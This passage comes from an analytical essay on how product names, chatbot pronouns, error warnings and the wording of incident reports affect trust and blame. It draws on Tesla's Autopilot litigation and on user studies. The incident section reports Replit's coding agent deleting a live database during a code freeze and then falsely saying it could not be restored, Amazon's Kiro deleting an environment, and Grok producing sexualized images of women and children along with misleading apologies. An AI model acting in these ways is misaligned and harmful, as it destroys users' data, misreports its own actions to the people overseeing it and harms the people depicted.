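Tesla complied with the DMV's order but is still contesting the finding behind it. In a complaint dated 13 February 2026, it asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). It wants the right to use both names again.

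Tesla argues that the DMV never proved that consumers were actually confused about whether the cars needed a driver, and its main evidence is its own warnings. Petrow-Cohen (2026), in *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*, reports the company's argument that everyone who buys or uses either system sees several plain notices that the car can't drive itself.

The warnings are a reasonable defence against the charge that buyers believed only the name. Buyers have other information too, and the drivers in Teoh's survey received no warnings. But the defence assumes that people read the warnings and that a warning fully corrects a first impression. If the name leads someone to expect a car that drives itself, they may take the warning for legal caution.

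In 2016, when German regulators called "Autopilot" misleading, Tesla published an online survey of its German customers and reported that 98% understood what the system could and couldn't do (Korosec, 2016, *Tesla to Germany*). In the California case, Tesla's polling expert found that roughly a third of buyers were at least partly confused about the systems' capabilities because of their names, according to Electrek, whose writer is openly hostile to Tesla's position.

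Both figures could be right. Being "partly confused" is a much looser standard than failing to understand the system, and the German survey asked people who already owned the car and could have learned its limits by driving it. Even 98% isn't entirely reassuring, because Tesla counts 1.1 million subscribers to Full Self-Driving, and 2% of them would be 22,000 drivers.

A separate group of buyers claimed that Tesla had deceived them into believing its cars could fully drive themselves. In October 2026 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled that they could not sue as a class. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* attributes the ruling to a lack of proof that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether the name "Full Self-Driving" misled anyone.

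### A different name in Europe

Tesla has since dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe without a court order. In April 2026, Dutch regulators approved a more restrictive version of the system than the American one and said that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". By October, Tesla's European websites were calling it "Tesla Assisted Driving". The change was meant to help win approval in more countries, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Germany had called the old name misleading, according to Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026).

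The new name again describes the person as the driver, with the system as their helper, which is close to instrument framing. To study the effect of the name, comparing Dutch drivers before and after the change would be better than comparing European drivers with Americans, who still use "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", because the software, roads and rules also differ between Europe and the United States. This holds as long as Tesla didn't update the software much in the same months. Drivers who learned the old name in the spring may also go on thinking of the system as self-driving.

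### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone. While he reached for it, the car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

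In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and wasn't a defendant. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

*Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), a law professor's account from Marquette Law School, lists the name Autopilot first among the design choices that the plaintiffs' lawyers criticized. But their main arguments didn't depend on the name. They argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using the system on roads it wasn't designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive.

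Marketing mattered because, under one of Florida's legal tests, a product is defective if it fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, and a company's public statements help to shape what consumers expect. Judge Beth Bloom therefore let the jury hear Musk's statements about Autopilot in general, but excluded those about future or fully self-driving cars. After hearing the evidence, she ruled that the statements could not be used to justify punitive damages, because McGee had never heard them and they hadn't caused the crash. These details come from Tesla's (2025) motion to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, in which the company complains that the plaintiffs' lawyers ignored the limits and told jurors that it had promised functions that didn't exist.

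So a name could count against Tesla on the question of defects if it affected what ordinary people expected, even if it did not affect McGee. Tesla argues that the plaintiffs offered no evidence that the name affected those expectations. Teoh's survey is closer to such evidence, although Teoh asked what drivers could safely do, not whether a car would brake for a parked SUV.

Tesla's defence again rests on its warnings. It describes them as clear and repeated, and McGee neither read nor followed them. Tesla says he knew that the car wasn't fully self-driving, wouldn't stop for a stop sign and required him to watch the road. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he wouldn't have crashed if he had been paying attention.

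The two halves of this defence don't fit together very well. If McGee never read the warnings, he must have learned the car's limits some other way, and the case provides little evidence about whether warnings work. The second half is stronger, because if he already knew the limits Tesla lists, a more accurate name would have taught him little. But the name might still have made him feel safe enough to look down, or he might have expected the car to alert him to an obstacle or brake for it. None of the three things he knew would rule out that expectation.

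The verdict can't show how much the name "Autopilot" influenced the jury. Jurors also heard about earlier crashes and about Tesla's handling of the data from McGee's car, and one of the plaintiffs' experts told the press afterwards that she thought the data explained the punitive damages. In an earlier trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, jurors found that Tesla bore no blame. The name was the same in both trials, so it can't explain the different results. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the driver in the earlier case had been drinking, and Benavides was the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party.

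Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). The case then went to a federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (快科技, 2026). Tesla owes $42.3 million in compensation, so the limit would be about $127 million, and the total would fall from about $242 million to $169 million. The states argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. That argument doesn't depend on what Tesla called the system.

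## Names, pronouns and warnings inside AI products

Tesla defended itself partly by pointing to the warnings that drivers see. Chatbot makers rely on similar warnings, such as a note near the text box that the AI can make mistakes. They also decide whether the chatbot has a name, says "I" or speaks aloud. These choices are easier to change than a newspaper's grammar or a company's habit of calling its software an "AI employee". Researchers have tested several of these choices on people using an AI, or something that looked like one.

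### "I found" or "the system found"

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults put 20 questions to what looked like a language model. The researchers had prepared the questions and answers, which covered medications, health, careers, travel and cooking. The answers began "Here's what I found" for half the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the other half. Within each group, about half also heard a synthetic voice read the answers. Participants rated how accurate each answer was, how risky it would be to rely on it if it was wrong, and whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end they rated how trustworthy and humanlike the system was.

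Saying "I" didn't make the system seem more humanlike or trustworthy. A spoken voice raised its humanlike score by about 0.7 points on a scale from 5 to 25 (roughly 0.17 standard deviations). The voice also raised accuracy ratings, even though the answers had the same content, but the increase was smaller for medications and careers than for other topics. It had no overall effect on perceived trustworthiness, perceived risk or people's intention to check the answers.

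"I" did matter for two topics. It made answers about medications seem more accurate and less risky, and answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" makes an answer full of medical detail sound expert, but makes an answer about a career sound like personal opinion. The two results are not fully independent, because the statistical model compares the effect of "I" on each topic with its average effect across topics, so a higher estimate for one topic means a lower one for at least one other. Each topic also had only four questions.

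This was a mild test of the pronoun. The researchers acknowledge that participants, who saw the same opening 20 times, may have stopped reading it. A commercial chatbot, by contrast, may also use "I" to apologize or give opinions. Both openings used agentive framing, since each described the AI as doing the finding, so the experiment can't show what would happen if the product displayed "Here are the results of your search" instead.

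Participants who found the system more humanlike also trusted it much more. But the humanlike score included a rating of competence, so anyone who thought the answers were good would tend to rate the system high on both humanlikeness and trust.

### Differences between generations

*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses data from 1,485 of the same participants, so it is not a second test of "I" or the voice. The sample had roughly equal numbers from four generations. The youngest group, Gen Z (aged 18 to 26), scored the system 1.1 points below average on the humanlike scale, about twice the effect of the voice in this sample. They also trusted it less and rated its answers as less accurate.

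Baby Boomers (aged 58 to 77) found the system more humanlike than average but, like Gen Z, rated its answers as less accurate. So people who see a system as humanlike don't always believe it more. The voice had a similar effect in every generation, and the pronoun again made no difference to how humanlike the system seemed.

Generations also differed in what they would check. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues' *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (2026), an abstract of an earlier version with 1,530 participants, reports that Baby Boomers were more likely to check information about medications and health disorders, and Gen Z information about cooking. A survey taken at one time can't separate the effect of being young from that of growing up with the internet.

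### A chatbot called Alex

Products usually combine a pronoun with other humanlike features. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested such combinations on 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Participants had a short conversation about everyday topics with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and all of them knew that it was an AI. The researchers varied two sets of features:

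- **Design.** The humanlike version had a human emoji and a local first name (Alex in English), replied at varying speeds and used informal language. The machinelike version had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral tone.
- **Sociability.** The sociable version was warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other version kept to facts and the task.

Each set raised the chatbot's humanlike rating by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the two together raised it by 0.39. Neither made the chatbot seem more competent or intelligent.

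To measure trust, the researchers had participants decide how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with real rewards. The most and least humanlike versions received almost exactly the same number of points (d = 0.002), and the analysis rules out a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations. Participants wrote more to the most humanlike version (d = 0.25), but it also wrote more to them and asked follow-up questions that invited replies.

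Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that the design may not have increased trust because participants found the chatbot more human but no more capable and no closer to their own goals. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this explanation. Across more than 2,000 interactions, a chatbot's competence predicted how much people trusted it but not how humanlike they found it. However, warmth also predicted trust, whereas participants in the cross-national study gave the warmer chatbot no more points. People may say they trust a friendly chatbot without being willing to stake more on it.

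### Brazil, Japan and the case against general restrictions

The overall result could hide differences between countries. In a questionnaire, Brazilians reported more trust after using a more humanlike chatbot, and were also more inclined to see the AI as a friend. Japanese participants reported less trust, but only with the version that had the humanlike design without the added warmth. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people in Japan are used to humanlike machines, expect more of them and notice when they seem inauthentic.

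That explanation may account for a difference that doesn't exist. The researchers compared three versions with the least humanlike one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. Chance alone would make about five of them significant. With about 100 people per version in each country, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory and warn against firm conclusions about any country, but they state in the abstract that the effects depended on culture. They also state there that humanlike design reliably raised anthropomorphism in every country, but the rise in the humanlike rating was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States.

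Schimmelpfennig and colleagues use these results to argue against blanket restrictions on humanlike AI. In ordinary conversations, they found no general increase in trust that could lead people to trust the AI too much. And in a separate study of 1,100 people in ten countries, 76% said they would prefer an AI more humanlike than the one they had just used. The researchers therefore want rules that depend on the use, the system and its users, with more freedom where little is at stake.

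This is a good argument against assuming that a human name always makes people trust a chatbot too much, but it doesn't identify the uses where such a name is safe. The conversations were about subjects like food, and the researchers note that medical, financial or emotional advice might produce different results. The game measured whether people would entrust points to the chatbot, not whether they would check its answer about two medicines. Critics who worry more about emotional attachment than trust might count the increase in engagement against the design. All four researchers did the work at Google, which sells its own chatbot.

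The ten-country study also suggests that removing a chatbot's name would leave most of the humanlike impression in place. When participants explained in their own words what made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% how well it understood their point of view and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, although 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious when asked in a questionnaire.

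None of the experiments here tests the effect of a name alone. Alex also came with an emoji and a new style of writing. Cohn and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it was called "Iris", but Iris also had a gender and a recorded human voice.

### Warnings about AI errors

A designer could add warnings that prompt people to check the chatbot's answers, without changing its personality. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants looked at pictures of tissue samples and judged whether each patient had an invented disease, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all with the same mix of colours. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

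In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, tested a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often participants misjudged samples with the mix of colours that the AI always got wrong.

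| Experiment and group | Errors with the AI on | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: No accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that stressing the AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy. The averages are consistent with that, but the difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted task.

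The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment but barely did so in the third. In a rough pooled estimate, it reduced errors by about 9 percentage points while the AI was on, with a margin of error of about 7. Unwarned participants misjudged about a third of these samples, compared with only 4% for people who never had the AI, so even the top of that range would remove only about half of the harm from the bad advice.

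Vicente and Matute also conclude that the warning kept people from carrying the AI's mistakes into their own later judgements. In the third experiment, the unwarned group differed significantly from people who never had the AI, while the warned group did not. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups (15% errors against 24%) was not significant, so the protection is plausible but not established.

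Not knowing that the AI could make mistakes doesn't seem to have been the main problem. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who had used the AI said they had noticed errors, whether or not they had seen the warning. On average, these participants put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They may have realized this only late in the task, or known that the AI made mistakes without recognizing one when it appeared.

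These warnings appeared once, before the task began. Two studies of language models, cited by Peters and Scharlau in the paper discussed next, suggest that timing may matter. A disclaimer shown before a conversation did not change people's attitudes to the model's answers (Metzger and colleagues, 2024), while one that stayed visible throughout reduced over-reliance (Bo and colleagues, 2024).

### When scepticism costs as much as it saves

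People who become more sceptical may also reject good advice. Vicente and Matute's task was unlikely to reveal this, because the correct answer was usually obvious and participants made few errors when the AI was right. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) used harder tasks. Its 131 participants sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out, or judged whether images were real or AI-generated. They first worked alone, then had advice from a simulated AI in another session. The AI's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45% and then returned to 90%.

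All participants read that the AI was very good but could make errors. Half also read that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The experiment therefore compared a mild warning with a stronger one and had no group without a warning.

Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′ ("d prime"), which shows how well someone tells two categories apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

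In the image task, the hit rate could be the share of fake images a person calls fake, and the false-alarm rate could be the share of real images they call fake. The function z converts each share into standard deviations. Someone who guesses scores 0, and someone with 80% hits and 20% false alarms scores about 1.7.

The AI's advice raised d′ by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other group. According to the abstract, the instruction worsened performance, but the two estimates overlap heavily, and in the discussion the researchers describe no change with a slight tendency to worsen. Only one of the four experiments showed a benefit, and it used shapes in the laboratory. The sceptical group gained less from correct advice, and the researchers found no clear sign that it was better protected from wrong advice.

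The acceptance rates show how this can happen. The sceptical group accepted 44.2% of the wrong advice, compared with 46.0% in the other group, and 85.1% of the right advice, compared with 85.9%. About 80% of the advice was right. In 1,000 decisions, the instruction would therefore have had roughly these effects:

errors avoided = 200 × 0.018 ≈ 4

errors added = 800 × 0.007 ≈ 6

These differences are too small to take literally, but the calculation shows why general scepticism is a poor remedy for an AI that is usually right. If the advice is right 95% of the time, a warning has to make people reject wrong advice 19 times as readily as right advice just to prevent as many errors as it causes.

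Participants' reported trust in the AI also did not match how much they seemed to rely on it. They said they trusted it less after its advice got worse, and their trust did not recover when the advice improved. Yet they performed as well with it at the end as at the start, which suggests that they went back to using it.

### Explaining what the AI gets wrong

A more specific warning might help people tell good advice from bad. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK who judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, participants saw a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. Beforehand, four groups saw either no examples, two confident predictions, two uncertain ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating,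 blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction.

The examples made little difference, whether they showed the AI at its best or its worst. Learning about the limitation shifted people's trust in individual predictions compared with seeing no examples, but not consistently across the analyses. It did not affect general trust in the system once the researchers adjusted for participants' earlier attitudes and knowledge.

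In Ventura and colleagues' study, the cases people saw and the introduction they read beforehand affected their trust in the AI about equally. The set of cases explained about 6% of the variation in unadjusted trust ratings, and the introduction another 5%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases mattered more, but their main evidence is the gap between each person's trust and the AI's actual performance on the cases that person saw. The AI performed better on some sets of cases than on others, so this gap would differ between sets even if everyone gave every prediction the same rating.

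Participants also never learned which predictions were correct, which may be why their trust did not become more accurate with practice. They only rated the AI, so the experiment could not detect whether a patient who reads that blurred photographs can cause wrong predictions would take a better photograph or see a doctor.

### What a designer can use

Suppose the pharmacy is redesigning its chatbot and wants customers to check important answers with a pharmacist.

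| Choice | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A human name | Tested only with other humanlike features | Together they made the chatbot seem more human, with no overall rise in trust in the cross-national study |
| "I" or "the system" | Tested directly | No overall effect; opposite effects for medications and careers |
| A warning shown once | Tested directly | Fewer errors in some experiments, little or no change in others |
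| A warning that stays visible | Tested in the study by Bo and colleagues | Less over-reliance |
| A sign-off naming the responsible person | Proposed only | Unknown |

The pharmacy has little reason to expect that removing the name Rosa or the word "I" would make customers check more. It may still prefer plainer wording to avoid suggesting that a person is replying. Cohn and colleagues recommend considering alternatives to "I" and using a voice only when the model is likely to be accurate. They based these proposals on their results but did not test whether following them prevents mistakes.

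A warning may work better if it appears next to the answers that most need checking. "Ask a pharmacist before combining these medicines" gives the customer a specific step to take, whereas "AI can make mistakes" could accompany any answer, even one about opening hours. This follows from the arithmetic of scepticism, but none of the experiments above compared the two kinds of warning. Tesla keeps a warning in view by including "(Supervised)" in the product's name, an approach that also needs testing.

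The pharmacy could also keep the wording and have people commit to their own answer before seeing the chatbot's. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on bad AI advice when they had to do this. It would suit a pharmacist reviewing the chatbot's answers better than a customer who came to the website because they didn't know the answer.

A sign-off might read "Maria Lopez, pharmacist, is responsible for this answer". It resembles Wiles and colleagues' advice to name a human owner for each AI agent, and it could make Lopez check more carefully because her name is on the answer. But customers might check less because they assume she has read every word. If she has ten seconds for each answer, she could also be blamed for a system she can't control. The pharmacy could measure how the sign-off affects checking by planting errors in a test set of answers, showing the sign-off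 on a random half, and counting the errors Lopez catches and the test customers who ask for a second opinion.

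## How AI failures are described in incident reports and the news

Suppose the pharmacist who signs off the chatbot's answers misses a wrong one, and a customer takes two medicines that are dangerous together. The pharmacy then has to write down what happened. An incident report should help people find the cause, prevent a repeat and decide who has to do what. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets similar aims for reports under the EU's AI law: early warning of harmful patterns, accountability, quick correction and public trust.

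Each of these purposes requires naming a different actor. To find the cause, an investigator has to know what the chatbot did, for example that it confused two drugs with similar names. To prevent a repeat, the pharmacy has to know what somebody can change, such as the list of drug names. To assign duties, the report has to name the person who will change it. "The chatbot gave a wrong answer" begins to explain the cause but doesn't give anyone a task. "The pharmacist approved a wrong answer" gives one person a duty, but if she had ten seconds for each answer, the next pharmacist will probably make the same mistake.

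### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs the code for an app that the user describes in ordinary language. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during a code freeze, when nothing in the live system is supposed to change. Lemkin then read in the agent's output that he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

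Lemkin, Replit chief executive Amjad Masad and three news outlets (Fortune, The Stack and SFist) each used a different grammatical subject when describing the data deletion. SFist's headline, *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), made the AI agent the subject.

| Account | Who or what is the doer | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lemkin's post | "@Replit", which could mean the company or its product | Lemkin himself |
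| Masad's post | "Replit agent" | Whoever let the agent reach live data |
| Fortune's headline | "An AI-powered coding tool" | Replit and Lemkin |
| SFist's headline | An "AI agent" that "panics" | Lemkin |
| The Stack's opening | "A vibe-coding CEO", meaning Lemkin | Whoever let the agent reach live data |

Fortune's headline calls the system a tool but still describes it as the one acting. Lemkin similarly wrote that he understood Replit was a tool, then complained that it "ignores all orders". So the label people give a system doesn't determine how they describe what happened.

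Masad's post shows that a company can use agentive framing without avoiding responsibility. He attributed the deletion to the agent, but added that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV reported that he also promised a refund and an investigation. Replit then began automatically separating the databases that developers experiment on from the live ones. The fix addressed a weakness in Replit's design that is not mentioned in any of the five opening lines.

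The Stack criticized Lemkin most harshly. It reported that Replit's own documentation described how to restore a project, so he could have checked the agent's claim. It also doubted that such a new test project should be called "production", and it named Anthropic as the supplier of the underlying models.

The word "panicked" came from the agent's own output after Lemkin questioned it. Fortune reported that the agent "admitted" to panicking, which presents that output as a confession. But the same agent had just produced a false statement about whether the data could be restored, so its explanation of its behavior may also be false. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related objection from Kambhampati and colleagues, who argue that calling a model's intermediate text its "thoughts" creates false confidence and has misled even experts. Investigators should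 check a chatbot's account of its own actions against the logs, as they would any other output.

### Amazon's "user error"

In December 2025, an interruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. It lasted 13 hours, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The Financial Times later reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working on (summarized in CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*).

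Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It added that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* accepts that a person could have made the same error, but points out that an AI agent made this one.

If both accounts are accurate, the interruption had two causes. Kiro deleted the environment instead of repairing it, and its permissions were broad enough to allow the deletion. Changing either would have prevented the interruption that day, so blaming "misconfigured access controls" doesn't justify the conclusion "not AI".

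How often a failure happens also matters more than whether it could happen with any tool. In a hypothetical example, engineers with broad permissions make 10,000 changes a month by hand, and one in 100,000 is destructive. An agent with the same permissions makes 50,000 changes a month, and one in 10,000 is destructive.

by hand: 10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.1 accidents a month

with the agent: 50,000 × 1/10,000 = 5 accidents a month

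The real rates could favour the agent. But a company that files the event under "user error" has less reason to find out.

The "user" here was one of Amazon's own engineers. Amazon also built Kiro and ran the service that failed, so its wording couldn't shift responsibility to another company, but it could protect the reputation of Kiro, which Amazon sells by subscription. "Misconfigured" leaves out who set the permissions and whether Kiro's design made the mistake easy. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use and were tracking adoption closely. If that pressure led engineers to give the agent more access than it needed, the report should also describe the managers' role. Otherwise, the engineer could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

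Amazon's safeguards include mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. This is useful whichever account is right, because a second engineer might notice permissions that are too broad for a person or an agent, but it doesn't change how readily Kiro deletes things. Amazon says it reviews every such incident, however small, to learn from it. According to TechRadar, though, it never published its internal report on this one, so outsiders can't tell whether its investigators also looked at Kiro's behaviour.

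### Grok's "apology"

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualized images. Grok generated the images and posted them publicly. A user then asked it for "a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened", and it wrote one. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) found that when another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok's output mocked the people who were upset.

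Many news outlets treated Grok's replies as official statements. Reuters' *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (2026) quoted Grok as saying "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". CP24, a Canadian news channel, ran a story with the same headline. User Mag's *Is anyone going to take accountability* lists the Guardian, Newsweek and The Hill among the outlets that quoted Grok as apologizing. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies", according to The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*.

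Quoting Grok as a source on xAI's response is a worse problem than using grammar that makes the system the doer. "Grok generated the images" uses that grammar and is accurate. "Grok says the lapses are being fixed" suggests that somebody at xAI had investigated and started work on a solution, and the "we" in the output strengthens that impression. The stories had no good evidence that anyone had done so. Many of them also left out the users who had asked for the images and the one who had asked for the apology.

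The promise was misleading. Several days after the first stories, Wired counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or states of undress that Grok had posted in under five minutes, according to Techdirt. The New York Times (2026) reports that X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 January, six days after the Reuters story, and later announced that it would block requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in the nine days to 8 January.

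In July 2025 xAI apologized for antisemitic posts by Grok and traced them to an update in the code around the model. NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* attributes the apology to xAI in its first sentence, but to the chatbot in its headline. Someone who read only the headline wouldn't know that the company had accepted fault.

The Present Age argues that headlines like these let Musk and his executives escape scrutiny. It suggests "xAI Responds to CSAM Reports With 'Legacy Media Lies'" instead (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). That headline would have been better because it reports what the company did. It is less clear whether the original headlines protected xAI. Several of them called Grok "Elon Musk's chatbot", so readers knew whose it was, and Reuters later changed its headline. The European Commission and authorities in Britain and Ireland still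 opened formal investigations into sexualized images from tools such as Grok, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul Weiss.

### What happens when journalists rewrite a car crash

Nobody seems to have tested these headlines on readers. The nearest experiment on news writing is about traffic crashes. In *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?*, Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 999 people to read one of three versions of an article about a crash involving a pedestrian. Participants then divided the blame, chose a punishment for the driver and judged ways to make roads safer.

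Participants blamed the pedestrian less and the driver more when the language focused on the driver instead of the pedestrian. The differences in wording affected nearly every measure, including what participants thought should be done. Some of the changes were small, such as adding "by a car" to "A pedestrian was hit and killed", an example from Rutgers University's *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?* (2020).

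The researchers modelled these changes on real journalism. They had earlier reviewed 200 articles about crashes, half involving pedestrians and half involving cyclists, and found that small wording choices consistently shifted blame towards the pedestrian or cyclist (Rutgers University's *Research*). The experiment therefore resembles news writing more closely than the sentence experiments about candles and napkins do.

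The result may still not apply to AI. Readers know that a car has a driver, so "by a car" makes them think of a person. "By an AI agent" does so less reliably, because readers may not know who built the agent, who gave it access or who was supposed to be watching it. A crash with a pedestrian also has two obvious parties, so people who blame one less will often blame the other more. After an AI failure, they could blame the developer, the company using the system, the person operating it or the machine.

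The traffic rewrite added a missing party to the sentence, which supports adding xAI to a headline but not necessarily removing Grok from it. This differs from the advice critics of AI language usually give. When Petersen and Almor changed who performed the action in an AI story, average responsibility barely changed, although *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites their study simply as evidence that such framing matters.

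### What the reporting schemes require

A reporting scheme can require reports to name those involved, whereas journalists can choose to leave them out. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer is an organization that uses it. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

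The provider normally has up to 15 days after learning of the incident to report it, 10 if somebody has died, and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or breaks the law on a large scale across several countries. It must also investigate, and before telling the authorities it must not change the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, such as by altering log files. A deployer that discovers an incident must tell the provider immediately, which means within 24 hours under the draft guidance. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duties.

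So the law assigns duties to organizations no matter who or what acts in the report's sentences. If the pharmacy's chatbot counted as high-risk, its maker would have to investigate even if every sentence in the report began with "the chatbot".

The EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. The amendment that did this, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 73, on incident reporting, is in a different chapter, so it seems to have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that decide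 which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so providers will probably have little to report under it before December 2027.

Wording could matter most in deciding whether an incident must be reported. The draft guidance uses a but-for test and includes indirect causes. If an AI misreads a scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis, the incident counts, even though a person made the final mistake. But the guidance also excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". A company that describes a failure as user error, as Amazon did, might conclude that it doesn't have to report it. If an authority learned of the incident another way, it could reply that the error was foreseeable and the incident therefore still counts.

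European law on medical devices handles this better because its definition of an incident, which the Commission quotes in a footnote, includes "use-error due to ergonomic features". If a nurse presses the wrong button because two buttons look alike, the device's design is part of the incident. A similar clause for AI could cover incidents where an agent's setup made it easy to grant it too much access.

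The guidance distinguishes providers, deployers, users and systems, but the Act's term "operator" doesn't identify the person using the system, because it covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors. The Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), begins with fields for the receiving authority, the dates of the incident and its detection, and the date when the "manufacturer" realized it was reportable. According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, the form has five sections, including separate ones for administrative information and system data.

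Replit's and Amazon's incidents probably wouldn't fall under Article 73, since writing software isn't in itself a high-risk use. Grok may be different, because the amendment gives the EU's AI Office sole supervision of AI systems built into very large online platforms, and the office will receive some serious-incident reports directly (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images if the provider hasn't put reasonable safeguards in place. Under that rule, a provider can't defend itself just by saying that a user wrote the prompt.

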